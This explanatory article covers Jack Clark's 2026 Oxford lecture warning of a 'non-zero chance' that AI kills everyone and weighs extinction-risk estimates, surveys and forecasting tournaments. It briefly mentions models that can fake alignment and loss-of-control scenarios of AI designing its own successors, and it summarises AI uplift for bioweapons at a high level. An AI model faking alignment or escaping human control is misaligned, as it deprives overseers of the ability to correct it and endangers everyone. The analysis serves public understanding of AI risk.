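# Jack Clark's Oxford warning: the chance that AI kills everyone, and the comparison with COVID-19

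## What Jack Clark said at Oxford

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. On 20 May 2026 he gave a lecture at the University of Oxford in which he said that AI could kill everyone on the planet. He also said that much of the world was in denial about what AI can do, and that societies which stand by will react too late, as they did with COVID-19. News outlets in Britain, Ireland and India reported the speech, and six days later Clark published a text of it himself. The wording differs slightly between these versions, and some of the differences affect what he claimed.

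### The speaker and his company

Clark was born in Brighton in 1988, studied English literature and came to AI through journalism. According to HAI Lab (2026), his host at Oxford, he wrote about supercomputers and neural networks for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek, and later became policy director of OpenAI. He left Bloomberg in August 2016. He explained at the time that AI was "more important than anything else" (thetranscriptdesk, 2026, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). That year he also started Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research that he still writes and that now has more than 100,000 readers.

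He left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic builds large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, converse and program. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as to profit, and since the lecture it has listed its shares on Nasdaq. Clarke (2026), in *UK needs to form Cobra committee for AI, says Anthropic co-founder*, an interview for the Observer held at the lecture venue, described a start-up that had promised to build AI more responsibly than its rival and that would soon be worth over $900 billion. (Cobra is the British government's emergency committee.)

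Clark had held his present post for two months when he spoke. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), Anthropic announced on 11 March that it was merging three teams into an Anthropic Institute, which would study the risks of AI under Clark's leadership, and that he would become head of public benefit. Anthropic says the Institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns about these risks while building frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), so talking publicly about the dangers of AI was part of Clark's job.

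### The occasion and the argument

Clark gave the second Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture, an annual event that Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) runs with the university's Institute for Ethics in AI and the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit for technologists interested in philosophy. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the first. Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026) introduces Clark as one of the institute's Founding Fellows. More than 400 people came to the Sohmen Concert Hall on a Wednesday afternoon, and most tickets went to members of the university. The 90-minute event was also a session of a graduate course, which HAI Lab's *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar* (2026) lists under the heading of autonomy in the age of agents. One attendee, softanimalsiyer (2026), recalled in *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* that somebody in the queue handed over a leaflet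 from Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the building of more powerful AI.

Jack Clark's Oxford lecture was officially titled "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not", and its abstract described a talk on how people can keep their mental autonomy among powerful machines. The abstract mentioned apocalyptic visions only as one end of the range of futures people imagine. The university's summary, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026), covers social change, human thought and autonomy, and does not mention extinction.

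The text that Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 458* on 26 May has a different title, "Explore the future, or retreat from the present", and a different emphasis. Clark told his audience that the talk was about planning for success, by which he meant that people go on building increasingly powerful AI systems, perhaps including systems that eventually build themselves. An AI system could be a success in this engineering sense and still be a disaster for everyone else, so a warning about extinction doesn't contradict the talk's theme.

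Clark began his argument with a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on more than 40 standard tests. He linked its rising lines to events: AI passed the bar exam in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and in 2026 Anthropic's own Claude Mythos found previously unknown flaws in software. He argued that all of these come from one underlying technology, whose performance grows fairly predictably with computing power and data. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities, so some further progress is locked in.

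Clark mentioned extinction at this point, in half a sentence. He was listing what follows from taking the trend seriously, including that people do not fully understand a technology that is "more grown than made". He included the extinction scenarios in that list and added that only hubris or insanity could make anyone think the work free of risk. In the next paragraph he turned to the good that AI could do for science, and then to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors without human researchers. He thought this could begin within two years.

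The rest of the lecture covered how AI had changed Clark's life and his company, and what he expected next. He predicted that by November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to matter for both science and bioweapons. He expected a team of humans and AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize in April 2027, autonomous companies to earn tens of millions of dollars in November 2027, and useful two-legged robots to arrive in April 2028. By December 2028, he expected AI to design its own successors. He also said that slowing the technology down would probably be good if anyone could do it "elegantly", but that rival companies and countries were in a race. He was still describing this difficulty in September, when he called it a "collective action problem", as Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) reported for NPR in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

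### Four records of what he said

Most people learned of the speech through the press. The Guardian covered it, and other outlets worked from the Guardian's account. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) led with the Nobel forecast, while the Indian broadcaster NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* (2026) led with the risk to humanity and contains the phrases that people now associate with the lecture.

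Clark's published text is the fullest record of the lecture, but it is not verbatim. He calls it "lightly edited for being read rather than being heard", and when he reaches the list of milestones he switches to the past tense and summarises what he told the audience. softanimalsiyer also took notes in the hall. An unsigned comment beneath them, worded as if Clark wrote it, thanks the writer for an accurate account. The notes are mostly accurate, but they record a forecast that a joint team would win a Nobel Prize in April 2027, whereas Clark forecast a discovery that would win one later. The Cosmos Institute published a lightly edited transcript of Clark's post-lecture conversation with its founder, Brendan McCord.

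| Record | Extinction | Denial | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV, press report | "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet"; "that risk hasn't gone away" | Many people are still in denial about AI's progress (paraphrase) | Failure to prepare for AI resembles failure to prepare for pandemics (paraphrase) |
| Clark, published text | It is possible to "concoct plausible scenarios" in which AI kills everyone on the planet | Outside Anthropic, much of the world "seems to be in denial" about what AI can do now, let alone in six months or a year | Societies were "forced into reactivity by acting too late in the face of the COVID exponential" |
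| softanimalsiyer, attendee's notes | "AI has a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" | "The World is in Denial" | The world failed to prepare until COVID "was already here" (paraphrase) |
| Cosmos Institute, conversation after the lecture | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "we could have done more scenario work and forecasting" |

### The extinction warning

Clark very probably said "non-zero chance". The phrase appears in both NDTV's report and the notes of an attendee, softanimalsiyer. The notes came out at least a week after the lecture, when the press quotation was already circulating, so the attendee could have taken the phrase from there. But the notes also record Clark going on to say that many people are planning for catastrophic risk and perhaps too few for success. NDTV's report doesn't include that remark, which suggests that the attendee wrote it down during the lecture.

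It is harder to say why the phrase is missing from Clark's own text. Elsewhere the editing was light. The Guardian's quotation about being forced into reactivity matches the published sentence almost word for word, and so does the wish to give "ourselves more time as a species". Where the records differ, the printed version is milder. NDTV quotes Clark as saying that AI would "soon be more capable than all of us collectively", whereas in print AI is "on a trajectory" to become so. He may have toned these lines down afterwards, or he may have improvised on stage and then published his prepared script. Something similar to the latter happened with a later speech, to the International Monetary Fund in October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, mentions ad-libbed remarks that the printed version does not include.

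The recording can confirm the wording, but not the motive. Cosmos Institute's *Explore the future, or retreat from the present* (2026) includes the full video and refers readers who want a transcript to Clark's newsletter, which has the edited text. If Clark kept to the order of that text, the warning comes before 12:24 in the video, when he turns to his own relationship with AI.

The two versions are close in logic but differ in tone. A non-zero chance is a claim about probability, though a very weak one, while a plausible scenario is a story about how something might happen. Anyone who calls a scenario plausible presumably gives it some chance of coming true, and Clark's next sentence, about hubris and insanity, commits him to there being some risk in building AI, if not that particular one. But people use the word "concoct" more often for excuses than for forecasts. The printed text also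 omits a separate point, that the risk "hasn't gone away". Clark thought that nobody had yet removed the reason for whatever people had feared from AI in earlier years.

NDTV reports that Clark spoke of plausible scenarios in which AI had a non-zero chance of killing everyone. Read strictly, this is weaker than the attendee's version, in which AI has such a chance without the qualification that the scenario is only plausible. Nobody recorded a number, and the warning does not explain how the killing would happen. Clark came closest to explaining it in the discussion afterwards, when, according to softanimalsiyer, he said that the misuse of AI for bioweapons is a more tractable problem than people think. He found alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, harder because models can fake it.

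### Denial, and the comparison with COVID-19

The records agree that Clark said people are in denial, but differ on what they are denying. In his own text, it is the capabilities of AI systems, both today's and those that will exist in six months or a year. Clarke's interview opens with the statement that Clark thinks "we are in denial", then describes the rest of us as having caught up with neither the benefits nor the risks. Someone who accepts every test score on Clark's graph but thinks the danger is small would be in denial according to the interview, but not according to Clark's text.

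Short versions of the published sentence leave out its context. Clark had just described returning from paternity leave in late February 2026 to find that some colleagues no longer wrote any code, but gave the work to Claude and checked the results. In one experiment, a single researcher had directed nine AI agents doing alignment research. Clark said Anthropic was changing how it worked before stronger systems arrived, and that "by comparison" much of the rest of the world seemed to be in denial. He was therefore comparing the rest of the world with a company that builds AI and uses it as much as it can. Almost any school, ministry or hospital would look slow by that standard, even if nobody there was in denial.

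Clark mentioned COVID-19 in one sentence of the published text, a few lines from the end. He warned that people who stand by while "synthetic intelligences multiply" will be forced to react, as societies were when they acted too late against the virus. He called the virus "exponential", meaning that it grew by a constant factor in each equal period of time, which looks harmless for a while and then suddenly does not. He was criticizing delay while the growth was already under way. In that part of the lecture, he wanted people to be ready for a transformed economy, in which machines trade among themselves, robots have capable brains, and a decade's worth of change happens in a year. He did not connect the pandemic to extinction, there or in any of the other records. Headlines and summaries that put the two side by side join remarks from opposite ends of a lecture that lasted more than half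 an hour.

Clark returned to COVID-19 in his conversation with McCord, this time as an example of inadequate planning before an outbreak. McCord had asked how AI companies and universities could take seriously the work of building good values into AI. Clark replied that they would have to accept that progress will continue and then model its consequences. He said that some modelling of fast-spreading viruses had existed before COVID-19, but people felt underprepared and could have done more. He used the point to argue for a small government forecasting team.

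These are two different criticisms. A country with excellent plans might still dither for weeks once cases begin to double, and a country that acts at once might find that nobody had thought about masks. NDTV and softanimalsiyer both treat the two as a general failure to prepare. Clark's example from Anthropic shows why they are worth separating. A team he runs had been tracking AI systems' growing skill at hacking. It had published its findings and done some preparation, but Mythos still arrived sooner than anyone there expected, and the preparation was insufficient.

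### The claims to be judged

Clark's remarks contain four claims, which depend on one another less than the news reports suggest. Someone could think the extinction risk negligible and still agree with Clark about denial, or reject the comparison with the pandemic and still want governments to plan.

1. **The risk exists.** There is a chance greater than zero that AI will kill every human being, and nothing so far has removed it. Clark attached no size to the chance and no date.
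2. **People are in denial.** Much of the world does not accept what AI systems can already do, or what they will be able to do within a year. The wider charge, that people also deny the dangers, appears in the Observer's account and needs its own evidence.
3. **Late action on COVID-19 is a fair comparison.** Societies that wait for AI to change them will be reduced to reacting, as they were in 2020. This has to hold for slow responses and for poor planning separately, since Clark blamed both.
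4. **Preparation should start now.** Clark's reason was that AI is likely to improve much faster than people expect, so that anyone who waits for certainty will have left it too late.

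## What "a non-zero chance" of extinction means

Of Clark's four claims, the claim that the risk exists is the easiest to accept because it commits him to so little. Probabilities run from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something that must, and "non-zero" excludes only 0. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion can agree with Clark, and so can someone who puts it at nine in ten, although the first has no reason to change any plans and the second should want every AI laboratory closed immediately.

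Even people who find the subject overblown usually accept Clark's literal claim. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is probably the field's best-known sceptic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of possible harms from AI, lists his estimate as below 0.01%. That is still a non-zero chance, and LeCun would contradict Clark only if he held that AI cannot possibly kill everyone.

Listeners will hear more in the phrase than this, and they are probably right to, because people rarely mention chances they consider negligible. In the published text, Clark also complains that competition between companies and between countries distracts people from what is "existential-to-the-species" about AI. That would be an odd complaint if he thought the chance was one in a billion. Still, none of this shows what probability he has in mind, and other people use the phrase even for large risks. Axios'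 *Here's how AI could kill us all* used it for a warning by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger backed that warning with a figure of more than 10% within a decade, according to *Will AI kill us all* (2026).

### Why a speaker might choose the phrase

Nobody recorded Clark's reasons for not giving a number, so any explanation is a guess. The simplest explanation is that he had no number he could defend. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20%. Yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. As a company's head of public benefit, Clark has more to lose from such a guess than Hinton, a retired professor.

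NDTV's report suggests another motive for not giving a number. Clark thought it important to state that the risk "hasn't gone away", and he could do that without one. Most of the lecture was about planning for AI's success, and a percentage would have dominated the coverage.

In 2025, Clark was on stage with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really, really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* put the 25% in its headline.

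People also interpret the same number very differently. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times smaller. Clark's phrase avoids such misunderstandings, but no future event could show him to be wrong.

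### The arithmetic

A "non-zero" chance of extinction can mean very different numbers of expected deaths. That number is the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a probability of one in a billion means about eight expected deaths, one in a million means 8,300, LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% means 830,000, 0.1% means 8.3 million, and 10% means 830 million.

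An estimate of extinction risk also needs to state the period it covers. Suppose the risk is 10% over ten years and the same in every year. If r is the risk in one year, humanity's chance of surviving all ten is (1 − r)^10, which must equal 0.9. So r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. If that yearly risk continued for a century, the total risk would be 65%. Dividing the total risk by the number of years is accurate enough when the risk is small, but not when it is large. A 70% risk over three years is 33% a year, while division gives 23%. Few people who worry about AI think the yearly risk is constant. They expect it to rise as the systems become more capable, or to fall if someone learns to control them. The conversion is useful mainly for comparing estimates that cover different periods.

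Expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes. Road accidents are many and mostly separate, so the expected number of deaths is close to the number who die each year. A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone works out to 8,300 expected deaths, but the number of people who die from extinction will be either zero or the whole population.

A 10% chance of losing everyone also has the same average death toll as the certain death of 830 million people. But the second disaster would leave about 7.5 billion people to rebuild and have children, while extinction would leave nobody. Ethicists disagree about how much the lost generations matter, but anyone who counts them at all will think expected deaths understate the harm of extinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, though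 an improbable event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

The calculation also leaves out AI's possible benefits, such as lives saved. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and a planner who cares about growth at all will tolerate some. The value of a decision depends on how much it changes the risk, however large the risk is. For example, a law that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% prevents 8.3 million expected deaths.

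### Pascal's mugging

If a vast harm makes a small probability matter, then perhaps a vast enough harm makes any probability matter, however small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But whatever tiny probability you give to the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Nobody should give up a wallet for this reason, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

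Narayanan and Kapoor think part of the AI safety movement has fallen for Pascal's mugging. Some people count extinction as the loss of every life that might ever exist, so for them even a minute probability of it outweighs every other problem in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's original wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is.

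One reply is that Pascal's mugging needs a probability like one in a quadrillion, whereas the estimates in the AI debate mostly lie between a fraction of 1% and well over 10%. People insure their houses against fire at such odds. This is a good reply for someone who gives a number, but someone who will only say "non-zero" can't use it. The charge of mugging would be fair if Clark's case for preparing rested on that phrase alone, but his stated reason is that AI will improve faster than people expect.

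Limiting the stakes also helps. If only people alive today count, extinction would kill at most 8.3 billion people, so a one-in-a-billion risk of it justifies about as much effort as a hazard that kills eight. People who also care about future generations can reach a similar result by assuming that each additional life adds less value than the one before, but they then have to explain why the last trillion people matter so little.

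Others would ignore probabilities below some threshold. But a 10% risk over ten years is about one in 35,000 per day, so a person who applied the threshold to each day separately could ignore the risk for the whole decade.

The most useful reply in practice is probably that remote possibilities exist on every side. Advanced AI might kill everyone, but it might also detect a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. If all we know is that both outcomes are possible, we can't say whether building AI or stopping it is safer. To decide, we need evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other, and an argument based on that evidence is no longer a Pascal's mugging.

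### What individuals have estimated

Amodei's 25%, the number people most often set beside Clark's warning, is the chance that things go really, really badly. That could happen with billions of people still alive, so the figure isn't an estimate of extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate, a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". That estimate covered both failures of the AI itself and misuse by people, organisations and states. Amodei's extinction risk can be no higher than these estimates, and he gave no date for either figure.

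Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, as reported by Axios, also has no time frame. According to Axios, some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. LeCun's figure is at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's, but both consider such estimates unreliable. LeCun told Axios that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

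Some of the newest individual estimates are higher and define the event more clearly. *Will AI kill us all* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

Estimates also change as people repeat them. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and his century ends in 2120, as Rose Hadshar points out in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports both figures as probabilities of extinction by 2100.

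### Asking thousands of researchers

A large survey might be better evidence than a list of famous names. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how each person got one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

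| What would cause it | Period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of all respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

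These are estimates of existential catastrophe, so they too cover more than extinction. A researcher who expected humans to live forever in comfortable captivity should have given a high number. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise presents the 14.4% as extinction risk.

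The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Losing control of AI is one way advances in AI could end in catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for all the ways together. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have had similar opinions. The most likely explanation is that a specific scenario frightens people more than a general one.

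Critics have focused on the 85% who did not reply, and suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) reasonably replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This refutes the idea that activists produced the result, but it raises another problem. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and someone who fits that description has no expertise on extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts have had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

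AI Impacts had also asked two of the questions in 2022, and the median answers were the same in both years. The group ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when the FAQ appeared.

### Making forecasters argue

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on mostly short-range political and economic questions. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

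The tournament had a separate question on extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, and another on a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. The table gives the median answers from Hadshar's article, followed by those from a newer panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026, starting the day before Clark's lecture. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newer results.

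| Event | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, asked in 2022 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, asked in 2022 | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Over 10% of people die, asked in 2022 | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die, asked in 2022 | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% of people die, asked in 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI experts | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
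| Over 10% of people die, asked in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the experts thought a catastrophe with survivors was four times as likely as extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely. Quoting a figure for catastrophe as if it were the chance that everyone dies therefore probably overstates that chance several times over.

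The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups together, but it didn't, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Some of the disagreement was about whether very advanced AI will arrive at all. In a follow-up survey, the institute told people to assume that AI able to replace human labour exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A sixfold gap remained, so most of the disagreement is about what such AI would do. When the institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, the worried group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

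The tournament gives no good reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% over the other. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. People's accuracy on these short-run questions did not correlate with their views on long-term risk.

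The 2026 results also don't show experts becoming more alarmed. The 2022 panel of experts put the unconditional chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the 2026 panel put it at 10% even assuming rapid progress. The panels were made up of different people, so this is only weak evidence against the impression that everyone close to the technology is growing more frightened. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus had a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

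### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should set all such figures aside. They argue that a state that stops people from building or releasing AI models owes them a reason, and that a forecaster's 10% isn't a reason unless the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it. So they examine the possible sources of such an estimate.

Most everyday risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer, for example, checks how many drivers of the same age in the same city have crashed. There are no similar cases to count for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't learn much from them about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A few estimates come from theory. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids,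 even though nobody has seen one hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so estimates of the risk from AI rest on personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They use a thought experiment about two forecasters to argue that a good record gives little reason to trust a person's judgement about rare events. The first forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. The second does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates the chance of anything less likely than that, possibly by a factor of thousands. Their scores differ only on these rare events, and the difference is tiny compared with the variation caused by chance in which events happen. If each answers a different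 set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling them apart takes about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

This is clever, but the huge numbers depend on the set-up. If both forecasters were given the same thousand questions about events with true probabilities below 1%, the second would expect ten of the events to happen when only about five would. A research group could in principle run that test, but it wouldn't validate the estimates of extinction, because someone who is good at judging rare floods and coups may still know nothing about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right on that point.

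Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the safety movement a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule that Metaculus uses also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, while one who says 1% about something that never happens loses almost nothing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) agrees that surveys may attract researchers with high hopes for the field. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

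Aryeh Englander replied to the essay in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Englander asked how they could know. If the uncertainty is as deep as they claim, it undermines their confidence too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would also require those policies to help if the risk is high.

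AI Impacts argues more generally that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that lets AI development continue is betting that the risk is tolerable, whether or not anybody writes down a percentage. AI Impacts also defends its survey on modest grounds. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false, which did not require accurate percentages.

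A product manager at Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable and work well alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI's progress, and accountability is a strong argument for those. It is a poor argument for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened.

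The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither needs a percentage to support measures that require little sacrifice and make sense at any of the estimated risks. They disagree about drastic measures, such as halting AI development, where it matters a lot whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. Current figures can't settle that question. But Narayanan and Kapoor haven't shown that the risk is small, and their argument doesn't refute Clark's claim, because he gave no figure for them to reject.

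### What to ask of a figure

The percentages in this debate describe different events, so it helps to check which event each one refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Their examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a computer failure that hurt no one might qualify if it were expensive enough. Clark's phrase "everyone on the planet" is unusually clear that no one would survive.

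Readers also need to know what period a risk estimate covers. At constant rates, a 10% risk within ten years is about twenty times as high in any given year as a 5% risk within a hundred years, although the total is only twice as large. Figures with no date, such as Amodei's and Irving's, can't be compared this way.

The conditions attached to a forecast are easier to overlook. Williams gave his figure of 70% on the assumption that governments and companies do nothing to slow down, and the 2026 panel's estimate for 2100 rises from 2% to 10% as the assumed speed of progress increases. Many other forecasts rest on unstated assumptions. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that one can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if people did nothing about it, and then estimate how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and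 they make it safer as they go. Some members of the 2026 panel gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything worse happened, so those figures are not a reason to avoid passing the laws.

Finally, the estimates depend on who answers and how they have to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. The form of the answer can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment on college graduates in which two ways of asking about existential risk from AI produced answers nearly a million times apart. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that people who had to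 write a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who had to write "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million.

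## Whether there are plausible ways AI could kill everyone

Clark did not describe the plausible scenarios he mentioned, but two of his predictions suggest what he had in mind. He predicted that AI would soon matter for biological weapons and that by the end of 2028 it would design its own successors. Axios divides experts' fears in much the same way, between people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it.

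In both stories, everyone dies only if several conditions all hold. Neither story can be more likely than its least likely condition, so one unlikely condition is enough to make extinction by that route unlikely.

### A biological weapon made with AI's help

For the biological scenario to end in extinction, someone has to want to release a disease that could kill everyone, and an AI system has to give that person help they could not get elsewhere. The person then has to do the laboratory work. The disease has to spread faster than anyone can stop it and reach even the people who hide.

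Few people want to kill everyone. Terrorists and governments that threaten mass murder usually want something from the survivors, and a disease that spares nobody would also kill the attackers. Still, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected an apocalypse and tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. It failed despite having money and trained scientists, which suggests that a lack of skill has been as much of an obstacle as a lack of intent.

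AI might supply some of the skill. In 2025 several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In one test, an OpenAI model did better than 94% of specialists at working out what had gone wrong in a virology procedure. Early trials comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet found little or no difference, but a later one, which used harmless tasks resembling the steps in acquiring a weapon, found that AI helped substantially. Some experts still think a novice would fail because of the equipment, regulated materials and complicated procedures required.

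Anthropic's reports on its own models now focus on how the models might assist or replace experts. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and whether a model could replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work. In the June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be above CB-1 but below CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

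Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. Outside researchers responded in *Review of the CB risk determination*, asking for new tests, more trials with people and independent assessments of the risk. The newest automated CB-2 test they knew of was from May, two generations of Mythos earlier.

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise that gave specialists 16 hours to solve a hard problem with the model's help. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of the 16 people who worked on it said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model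 tended to overrate how new its ideas were. thezvi accepts the verdict but fairly complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it, so outsiders can't tell how close the next model will be to CB-2.

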